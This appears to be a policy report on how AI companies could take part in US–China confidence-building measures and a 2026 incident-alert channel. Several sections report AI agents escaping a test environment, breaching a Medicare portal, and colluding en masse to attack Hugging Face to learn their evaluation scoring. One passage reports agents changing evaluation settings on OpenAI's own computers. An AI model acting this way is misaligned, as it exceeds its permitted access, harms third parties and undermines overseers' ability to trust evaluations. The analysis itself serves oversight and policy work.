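| Create a new international mechanism for exchanges on safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN group of governmental experts on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

In a group like this, a difference of a tenth of a point means little. The larger gaps suggest that delegates preferred measures that committed them to less. Writing a national strategy, which needs nobody else's agreement, ranked first for acceptability. Agreeing on principles for high-risk uses ranked first for impact but was less acceptable, probably because it would end in a political commitment. Some delegates also worried about adding another forum.

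None of the 16 options gave companies a duty, although Microsoft helped fund UNIDIR's work on AI. The options also left out a hotline and included incident reporting only as a possible topic for unofficial exchanges. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what states would think of the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026.

The two lists overlap on testing. Developers have much of the practical experience of testing frontier models, so a government that promised to share lessons from testing would have to get many of them from companies. Testing is a promising subject for a joint effort because states found it acceptable and companies already publish some of their results.

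### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at the opening of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. In its press release, the British government called the agreement a world first because companies from so many regions had joined.

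AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full text of the eight commitments. Under the main ones, a company first decides what level of severe risk it would find intolerable. For example, it might decide not to release a model that could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. It then tests its models against that threshold and adds safeguards if a model reaches it. The company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold.

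Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. It must publish how it carries out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where it has its headquarters.

Under that arrangement, China would rely on the US government for the confidential part of OpenAI's disclosures, and the United States would rely on the Chinese government for the confidential part of Zhipu's. The companies also agreed that their thresholds should align with "relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". If the two governments agreed on a definition of a serious AI incident, the companies would already have promised to take that definition into account.

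By February 2025 the British government had added more companies to its list, bringing the total to 20, according to the update note on its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The additions included two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

### Whether the signatories complied

There was already reason to doubt voluntary commitments before the Seoul summit. Four major developers agreed at Britain's Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British safety institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

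The Seoul signatories had until the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to publish a safety framework setting out their thresholds and procedures. That month the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 had not fully kept the promise. They included Mistral, Meta and xAI, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), published in the Journal of Cyber Policy.

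*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that nine months later, eight of the 20 signatories still had not published a framework. The eight included all three Chinese companies and five from other countries, so nationality does not fully explain the failure.

The published frameworks were weak too. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 developers. A company that copied the best practice of each of its competitors would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Many commitments were so vague that a reader could not predict what the company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

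These grades cover only written frameworks, and a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice. But a rival government has to rely largely on documents because it cannot watch the company at work. A vague framework therefore does much less to make a developer predictable than a Helsinki notice does for an army.

The signatories are mostly supporters. They made promises in their own names, but no board can suspend them the way the private security companies' association can suspend a member. Britain and South Korea can criticise a company that falls short, but the text does not let them do more. The frameworks may become more important as lawmakers build on them. A company legally required to publish and follow one becomes an implementer, and its own government can punish it if it doesn't.

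### The Chinese companies' pledge

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed safety commitments in December 2024 through the government-backed Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support safety research.

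Much of this matches the Seoul text, but the Chinese pledge had no equivalent of the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, so foreigners have even less to check. In China, the companies' own regulators may matter more than foreign readers, because ministries could delay the products of a developer that neglected the pledge.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu did not sign in Seoul, so the two pledges together cover many more of the leading developers than either does alone. They could become a matching arrangement in which each government is responsible for its own companies. Neither pledge currently provides a way for American and Chinese developers to complain about each other, and the signatories have no common format for reporting what they have done.

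### A proposal for limits in late 2026

By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the difficulty: each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to the rest.

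In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that voluntary safety commitments should become mandatory and that auditors, governments or international bodies should enforce them (Mink, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). In November, he proposed a common measure called perplexity and published OpenAI's scores.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability p that it assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. For N words:

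perplexity = e^L, where L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

If the model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. L is the "loss" that developers reduce in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the wider proposal on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human ability, and proof of sufficient safeguards before a developer passes each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not say where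 that limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to a developer that did not.

Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". The criticism is fair, because the proposed limit has no number and can change. But OpenAI also said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the pause is better evidence of restraint than the proposal, because OpenAI had to give something up.

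Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems or writing working code. Loss does not measure the gains from that stage, so it misses much of what makes a model capable.

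Some evidence supports this objection. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability still rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models. By that estimate, a cap on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most. The range of uncertainty is wide, from 35% to 75%, and the leading closed models may behave differently, especially if a cap gave developers a new reason to improve them in other ways.

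The proposal combines two steps that a rival state would judge differently. The first, publishing perplexity scores, resembles a transparency CBM, and both companies have now done it. The second, a cap on ability, is closer to an arms limit because it restricts what a developer may build, and the companies have not agreed on one. Kaplan describes limits that each developer would adopt individually. This might reduce the problems that competition law creates for agreements between competitors, but each developer would be free to drop its limit.

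### How the agreement might look from Beijing

The companies' disclosures reached Chinese readers quickly. On the morning of 5 December, Beijing time, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The newest scored well above the company's best public model, Fable 5.2. OpenAI's figures also included an unreleased November model.

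A Chinese official could learn from these charts roughly how fast the American companies were improving, without waiting for a release or relying on spies. A CBM can be useful even if the information it provides might be alarming. Advance notice of a large military exercise, for example, can worry neighbouring countries, but they are still better off knowing.

It is harder to say whether the official should believe the figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI. A company has less reason to invent figures if publishing them gives up an advantage. But a steadily improving curve may also impress investors, so the lost advantage does not prove that the company is honest. China also cannot check a score from a model inside an American data centre the way it can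 check a satellite's path with radar.

Promised limits would be less reassuring than published scores, because the American government could override the limits. OpenAI acknowledged in its statement that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, and in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict who could use its models. China would have to consider whether, in a crisis, the American government might press a company to build a system more powerful than its limit allowed. The companies' agreement would not prevent this. The United States would have made no promise itself, so China would have no claim against it if a company exceeded the limit on its own initiative.

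Beijing might still welcome a limit for competitive reasons. Chinese experts have admitted in unofficial talks that China is behind in some areas of AI. If the American companies stopped at a fixed level, Chinese developers could catch up. That possibility would also make a purely American agreement unstable, since the companies would face pressure to abandon it as Chinese models approached the limit. The petition's signatories were probably right to ask for an international framework instead of a pact among employers in one country.

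If Chinese developers joined, perplexity would have a practical advantage because a tester could measure it without seeing the developers' models or how they were trained. The tester would send a secret passage to each model and receive only the probabilities. Both sides would have to accept the tester, and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord provides no precedent because it has no auditor. The tester would also need a way to confirm that each developer had presented its strongest model, released or unreleased.

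## The 2026 United States–China incident channel

When American AI developers limit themselves, the US government promises China nothing. In September 2026, however, the two governments promised each other a direct channel for warnings of serious AI incidents. Each government published one sentence about the channel, and neither sentence mentions companies, although most warnings would have to start with a company engineer noticing that something had gone wrong.

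### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced models and complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

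The talks probably stalled because each side raised a subject that the other would not negotiate. The American specialists did not intend to trade away export controls on chips, and a Chinese diplomat who manages relations with Washington was probably not the best person to explain how a Chinese developer tests its models. Engineers could have helped explain the testing, but they could not have settled the dispute over export controls. The change of administration then replaced the American officials who had taken part.

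Accounts differ on how far Xi and President Trump revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Chow writes that they agreed to launch new talks on AI safety. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, say they discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it.

Company executives were at the summit. According to Fudan University, the White House's first list of travellers included 16 business leaders but not Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, who attended anyway. Nvidia's business in China depends on export licences, so we can infer little from his presence about whether governments wanted companies' help with AI incidents.

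### The September agreement

On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. In a CNBC interview, reported in Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he said he wanted the two sides to work out protocols for the main risks, including agents that escape control and attacks by non-state actors.

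China's commerce ministry called the meeting, led by He and Bessent, the two countries' first dialogue on AI (Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). That description leaves out the earlier Geneva talks, perhaps because the ministry was counting only talks held under the bilateral trade consultations. The ministry also said that follow-up work would stay under those consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

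Trade officials have one advantage in that they meet often, and the New York meeting was part of the eighth round of their consultations. But an AI channel that grows out of trade talks could suffer when those talks go badly, and no one would normally report a malfunctioning model to Bessent's department or He's office.

The summit in Washington followed a few days later. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing one, and China's State Council published its own version the next day.

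ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and State Council texts. Both include a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the State Council wrote "in November 2026". The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use that term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI", as does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

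The difference in names is harmless because everyone knows what both mean, but a similar difference over the word "incident" would cause problems. Neither sentence defines "incident", sets a date for opening the channel or specifies what a government must do when it receives a warning. Both state what the two leaders agreed, with none of the detailed duties in the 1963 hotline memorandum.

The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. An AI fault in a weapon could fall under either the AI channel or the military one, so officials would have to know in advance which to use.

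### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two days before the meeting, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

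Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but that they "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

Bessent gave a more specific account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describing an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But within one interview, Bessent described the agreement as covering first "any military decisions" and then any "major military operation", and the second would leave out most of what an army does. A human can also take part in a decision by approving a computer's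 recommendation in a few seconds, so the agreement's effect depends heavily on details that Bessent did not give.

Both men gave the American account, and neither man's reported remarks after the meeting made clear how the incident channel would work. The two leaders expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) argues that the two governments should use the next round of talks to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would build on Bessent's interest in testing. Developers would be implementers, since each government would have to impose the agreed steps at home. Such requirements would be much harder to agree on than a telephone line, because Trump had just ruled out strong regulation.

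### Three company heads at the Security Council

On 23 September, between the New York talks and the summit, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council. Roytburg describes what each asked for.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, followed by a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face thought the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI itself.

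Washington and Beijing began with the step that Amodei put last. The Cold War record suggests that their order is easier. The Washington–Moscow hotline opened without a verification system, and a government can benefit from a warning even if it can't verify all of it. Amodei's order makes more sense for a worldwide system in which countries would act on alerts from states they hardly know.

Altman's request needed the least from governments, since a company can report its own incidents whenever it likes. Delangue spoke for a company that had been attacked. His concern about concentration is also a practical one here, because an alert system made up of two governments and a few large developers could easily leave out the businesses that most need a warning.

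Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". China shares this complaint about American chip controls.

Trump had already told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The morning after the Security Council session, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). He said this was also China's position. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI must always remain under human control.

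The United States turned down shared global rules and, within two days, accepted a two-country version of the alert system. The speeches can't have prompted the American proposal, because Bessent had announced it three days earlier. The companies' longer public campaign, which included Amodei's 12 September essay calling for a slowdown, may have helped.

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 28 September that the UN should have a central role in governing AI and that China was ready to continue its dialogue with the United States (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). For now, direct dialogue is the only one of these two routes that both governments accept.

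### Which incidents would count

Bessent has described the channel's purpose in at least two ways. In September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. By November, according to EconoTimes, he was speaking of serious incidents involving either side's models. Three events from 2026 show that these thresholds are quite different.

The first is a misreading by the US military. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, recounts a CNN report of 18 September based on four sources. During that spring's US–Iran conflict, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. The military cancelled the operation after a senior analyst reread the report at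 the last moment and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment.

The other two events involved OpenAI's agents. In June an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July a large group of agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

| Possible threshold | Cargo ship | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious incident involving one side's models, anywhere | Arguably, though the military stopped in time | Arguably, though the direct effects were minor | Yes |
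| A threat to the other side's national security | Yes | No | Only if the attack could have spread to Chinese systems |
| Actual harm to the other side's people or property | No | No | Only if it harmed Chinese users of the platform |

Under the broad threshold, China would learn of American failures that did not affect it, which might embarrass Washington and be useful to Beijing. Under the narrow ones, each government would have to judge what threatens the other. Huxiu calls the threshold the main unsettled question and says China does not want one side to define it alone. Beijing made the same objection in 2022, when Washington decided by itself which close approaches in orbit deserved a warning.

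Huxiu also suggests that the misreading led to the channel, since CNN's report appeared two days before the talks in New York. Neither government has connected the two, and the leaders had been discussing AI talks since May, so the timing is weak evidence. The episode is still a good test of any design that relies on companies. The chatbot's developer might well have been unable to see what a military analyst was asking it, particularly on a classified network. Only the American armed forces could have warned China, and to do so they would have had to admit to nearly boarding a Chinese ship by mistake.

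### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an American developer is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes its closed environment and enters the servers of a Chinese cloud company. If the two governments use the channel as the published statements imply, a warning about the agent has to pass through four organisations.

| Step | Who acts | What they have to decide | What can hold up the warning |
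|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer's engineers | Whether the odd activity is a fault, a user's misuse or a theft | Incomplete logs, or a test that nobody is watching |
| Report | The developer's managers and lawyers | Whether it is serious enough to tell the government | Fear of lawsuits, or no legal deadline |
| Assessment | An American agency | Whether the report is right and how much of it China may see | Doubt about which agency is in charge |
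| Warning | American and Chinese duty officers | Whether the message is genuine and who needs it | Translation, or a call that nobody answers |
| Domestic warning | A Chinese agency | Which company is affected | No list of company contacts, or suspicion that the message is a trick |
| Response | The Chinese company | What to disconnect and which records to keep | Missing technical details that the American agency removed |

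The warning passes from the developer to the American agency, then to the Chinese agency, and then to the Chinese cloud company. If each transfer takes four hours, the cloud company hears about the intrusion 12 hours after the developer's engineers understood it. If the cloud company's engineers then ask which accounts the agent used, the question and the answer each take another 12 hours, bringing the total to a day and a half. These numbers are only illustrative, but such delays are why satellite operators prefer to contact each other directly.

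The cloud company may also notice the intrusion first and tell Beijing that American computers are attacking it. Chinese officials would then have to interpret that report while the developer's lawyers were still reviewing the warning. The officials would probably first suspect American intelligence agencies, which have good reason to break into a Chinese cloud company.

For that reason the first message should not wait for a full explanation. It could give a few types of information agreed in advance, including the addresses of the computers involved. It could also say that the US government had not ordered the intrusion, and promise another message within a few hours. A developer can supply the technical facts, but the statement about the government's intentions has to come from the government itself.

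Once the two governments have exchanged that first message, they could let the two companies' engineers discuss follow-up questions about addresses, accounts and logs directly, with an official from each side listening. The answers would arrive in minutes, and both governments could keep control of the political discussion.

### Where the delay arose in 2026

The Medicare breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, two to four months later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia is a close American ally and did not need a hotline to hear from an American company. Its prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

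These dates do not show how much of the delay was slow detection and how much was slow reporting. Either way, the warning was delayed before it reached the affected country's government, and a faster line between capitals would have cut only a few hours from a delay of several months. Also in September, Altman asked the Security Council for fast, shared incident reporting.

Hugging Face knew much sooner that something was wrong, because its staff were fighting off the attack in July, but they could not see from their side why the agents were attacking. In August, the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how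 the evaluation scored them.

Nobody attacked by 700 coordinated agents would guess that motive. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, the evidence most likely to calm Beijing would have been in OpenAI's logs, and METR did not publish its analysis of those logs until weeks later. The comparison is a little unfair, because METR was conducting a careful investigation rather than sending an alert. But it suggests that explaining an incident may take far longer than announcing it, and that the two governments would have to keep talking in the meantime.

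One part of the episode had no outside victim. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI says that on 19 July five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers and changed evaluation settings. Governments are unlikely to hear of an event like that unless the company reports it.

Companies have some reason to stay quiet about incidents. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, the Los Angeles Times reported. Bessent had told CNBC in September that the fault lay with OpenAI's management, not with "a group of agents" (the wording comes from Now Finance's Chinese translation), and that AI labs could slow down whenever they liked. He was right to hold the company responsible. But because the official in charge of the channel has publicly assigned blame, a developer's lawyers will want to check every word of a report before sending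 it to him.

A legal deadline would help more than goodwill. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is much shorter than the Medicare delay but still much too long for a crisis, and a state office would not be the one to send a message to Beijing. A federal rule could require a brief first notice within hours and a full report later, and could provide that wrong early guesses would not count against the developer in court.

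### Designs for the channel

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel requires the two governments to accept that they have weaknesses in common, but not to trust each other first. He would start with named points of contact, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures. None of these requires companies to be present, though a classification scheme written without them might not match what engineers see.

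The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has favoured putting a civilian agency in charge. This would clearly help with China, which has repeatedly cut off military contacts during political disputes. A developer may also find it easier to call a civilian agency at night than a military command. But a civilian agency might not know about something like the cargo ship, or have the authority to discuss it.

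Under a later IAPS plan, industry representatives would take part through subgroups, as advisers in the terms used for other CBMs. They could help officials define a loss of control or agree on what a first message should contain, and then leave governments to send and answer alerts. If each government chooses its own representatives, this avoids the UN's problem of one state vetoing another's companies.

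It does not settle which companies those would be. Washington could add Hugging Face, a cloud provider or a bank to the large developers, so that the subgroup also heard from companies affected by incidents. Beijing would have a similar choice between its leading developers and the many businesses that run their open models.

Singer leaves more to governments, advising that in unofficial dialogues officials should consult developers but watch for the companies' own interests. In an incident channel, those interests would most obviously affect the reporting threshold. A developer would like a high one, so that it rarely has to report. It might also want its competitors to report more than it does. Officials could test a proposed threshold by asking each developer separately which of its incidents in the past year would have qualified, and comparing the answers with what outside evaluators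 had found.

The two IAPS designs and Singer's advice are compatible. A civilian agency could run the line, industry subgroups could prepare the definitions, and officials could make the final decisions. None of these proposals would have shortened the Medicare delay without a domestic duty to report.

Lim and Kok list private-sector involvement as a key element missing from the proposed system. They also quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who thinks the channel could work as a confidence-building measure that is easy for both countries to adopt, but questions whether they would use it.

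### Why earlier lines went unanswered

The United States and China have had a telephone line between their presidents since 1998. In May 1999, American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, and President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from President Clinton for about a week.

In April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador in Beijing spent hours trying to reach someone who would speak to him. The two militaries agreed on their own telephone link in 2008, but China refused the US defense secretary's call after the balloon incident of 2023.

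There are several explanations for why China leaves crisis calls unanswered, and each is probably partly true. Senior Chinese leaders tend to agree on a position before anyone speaks for the country, so an official who answers in the first hours has no authorised message to give. Refusing a call can also be a protest. In 2023 the Chinese defence ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Some Chinese strategists also object to crisis lines in principle, comparing them to seat belts for a reckless driver. They argue that if a line makes accidents less dangerous, American ships and aircraft will keep coming close to China's coast.

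At least one contact succeeded. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, had intelligence that China feared an American attack. He called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, who took the call, and told him that no attack was coming. The two already knew each other and their staffs had arranged the conversation, which fits the argument in the title of Kelly and colleagues' article that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. The call was also easier to take than those of 1999 and 2001, because no Chinese citizen had just died and Li did not have to respond to an accusation.

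Company involvement would do little if Beijing refused to answer as a protest, because it could tell Chinese developers not to answer either, and they would be foolish to disobey. The seat-belt objection might be weaker for AI, because Chinese developers' models can escape control too, and China would sometimes be the one sending the warning. That gives both governments a reason to value the channel, whether or not companies take part.

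Companies could help when an official has not been authorised to say anything. A duty officer in Beijing may need the leadership's approval to discuss whether the United States is to blame for an intrusion, but should not need it to pass a list of computer addresses to a cloud company. If the two governments agree in advance that such a list requires no reply and implies no acceptance of the American explanation, the warning can be useful while the leaders are still deciding what to say. To make sure the list is accurate, the agency in Washington needs to have an engineer from the developer on the telephone.

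Western satellite operators' contacts with individuals in China are a partial precedent, since they worked even when official warnings went unacknowledged. They are a less convincing model for an AI incident in which one country has been attacked and a company from the other is at fault.

Regular tests would show whether anyone answers. The two duty offices could exchange a message every week and, a few times a year, each practice reaching a developer's engineer at night. If a reply was missed, officials could fix the staffing problem the next morning, rather than discover it during a crisis, when the other government would have to interpret the silence.

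## Benefits and dangers of each form of participation

The table sorts the earlier cases by the private body's form of participation. Some bodies had more than one form of participation, and the chemical makers moved through three.

| Case | Form | What the private body contributed | Who answered for breaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross and prisoners of war | Intermediary | Visits, lists of prisoners, discretion | The state holding the prisoners | Strong treaty rights, though a government can still keep delegates out in practice |
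| Red Cross and Cuba, 1962 | Intermediary (planned) | A reputation for neutrality | Nobody, since no inspection took place | Both superpowers agreed within days, but the missiles left first |
| Space Data Association | Parties to a private contract | Planned satellite positions | The member at fault, in court | No alleged misuse by 2024, but only about 30 members |
| Private security companies | Parties to their own code | Promises on the use of force, access for monitors | The company, before a board that includes governments | Membership grew when clients required it; the effect on civilians is unknown |
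| Chemical makers | Advisers, supporters, then implementers | Trial inspections, production figures, entry to plants | The company to its government, and the government to other states | Routine inspections, 200 of them in 2025 |
| Drug companies | Advisers | Objections to visits and declarations | Nobody, since the protocol never took effect | A weaker draft, which the United States then rejected |
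| Starlink near China's space station | Close to an implementer | Orbital data for the US government | The United States | A complaint to the UN, then slow growth in direct contact |
| Cybersecurity Tech Accord | Supporters | A pledge not to help attack the innocent | Nobody | Outsiders cannot test the pledge |
| UN cyber talks | Would-be advisers | Papers and technical briefings | States only | States blocked more than half the applicants in 2026 |
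| Unofficial AI dialogues | Advisers | Knowledge of testing | Nobody | Some shared ideas, and official alarm over a request for Mythos |
| Seoul commitments | Supporters | Safety frameworks | Nobody formally | Eight of 20 companies missed the deadline by at least nine months |
| 2026 incident channel | None yet | Nothing formal | The two governments | Neither government has explained how it will work |

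These cases are too few and too different to prove that one form works best. But the companies that kept supplying information mostly had a commercial reason to do so, and somebody could penalise them if they stopped. A chemical maker could be prosecuted at home, and a satellite operator could be sued or have a satellite destroyed. The Seoul signatories risked little more than bad publicity.

### What companies know and control

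The main argument for including AI developers is that they have the technical knowledge. Asia Society finds that in both countries, small teams at the leading labs know how to build and test frontier models, while the agencies with legal authority mostly lack that knowledge. Even CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, depends on voluntary agreements with developers and cannot stop a release.

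However, a developer is not always the first to learn of an incident. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado tested a set of reporting rules on real events. Some state-run influence campaigns had left no sign in any developer's systems, and only intelligence services and journalists detected them. In other cases, the developer sees only the beginning of an incident. For example, it may notice that a thief has copied a model but never find out what the thief did with it.

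Developers' control over a model depends on how they released it. A closed model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can cut off a user or withdraw the model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 after the government ordered it to stop foreigners from using the model. But anyone can download, change and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall those copies. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that almost all Chinese models are open. American developers could therefore often stop a misbehaving model, while Chinese developers could stop only the copies they host themselves. Developers' control over their models is a good reason to involve OpenAI, but a weaker reason to involve DeepSeek.

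Companies can also act faster than ministries, at least inside their own systems, where an engineer can shut down an agent in minutes. Telling outsiders takes longer because lawyers get involved, and in the Medicare case the Australian government waited months. This speed is a reason to let companies contain an incident themselves, but not to let them choose when to report it.

### How much a warning can change a rival's mind

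Suppose Chinese officials find American computers inside a Chinese bank's network. They think there is a 60% chance that the US government ordered an attack and a 40% chance that an AI agent malfunctioned. Then a warning arrives that says it was a malfunction. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The warning should change their minds only if the sender would be more likely to send it after a malfunction than after an attack. Let m be the chance that the sender would send this warning after a real malfunction, and a the chance that it would send the same warning to cover up an attack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

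P(attack | warning) = 0.6a / (0.6a + 0.4m)

| Sender | a | m | Belief in an attack after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has little to gain from a false warning | 10% | 80% | 16% |
| Gains from hiding its fault | 50% | 80% | 48% |
| Would call anything a malfunction | 80% | 80% | 60%, so no change |
| Includes evidence that an attacker would not give away | 2% | 80% | 4% |

A warning from the first sender cuts the officials' belief in an attack from 60% to 16%. If the sender gains from hiding its fault, the belief falls only to 48%, which might not be enough to stop retaliation. A government that had ordered an attack would want to call it a malfunction, and so would a developer that had secretly helped. A developer also has a reason to falsely blame a malicious user, because that would harm it less than admitting that its safeguards failed.

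As the last row shows, a developer could make its government's warning more convincing by supplying a full list of the computers that the agent controlled. The bank could use the list to lock those computers out, and a real attacker would not want to lose that access. The bank could check every address on the list against its own records, but it could not be sure that the list was complete.

Once a channel exists, the absence of a warning also becomes evidence of an attack. With the first sender's numbers, officials who received no warning would raise their estimate of the probability of an attack from 60% to 87%. A developer that hid a malfunction could therefore do more damage than if there were no channel.

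If developers reported so few malfunctions that m fell to 30%, officials would learn less from both warnings and silence. A warning would reduce the belief only to 33%, and silence would raise it only to 66%.

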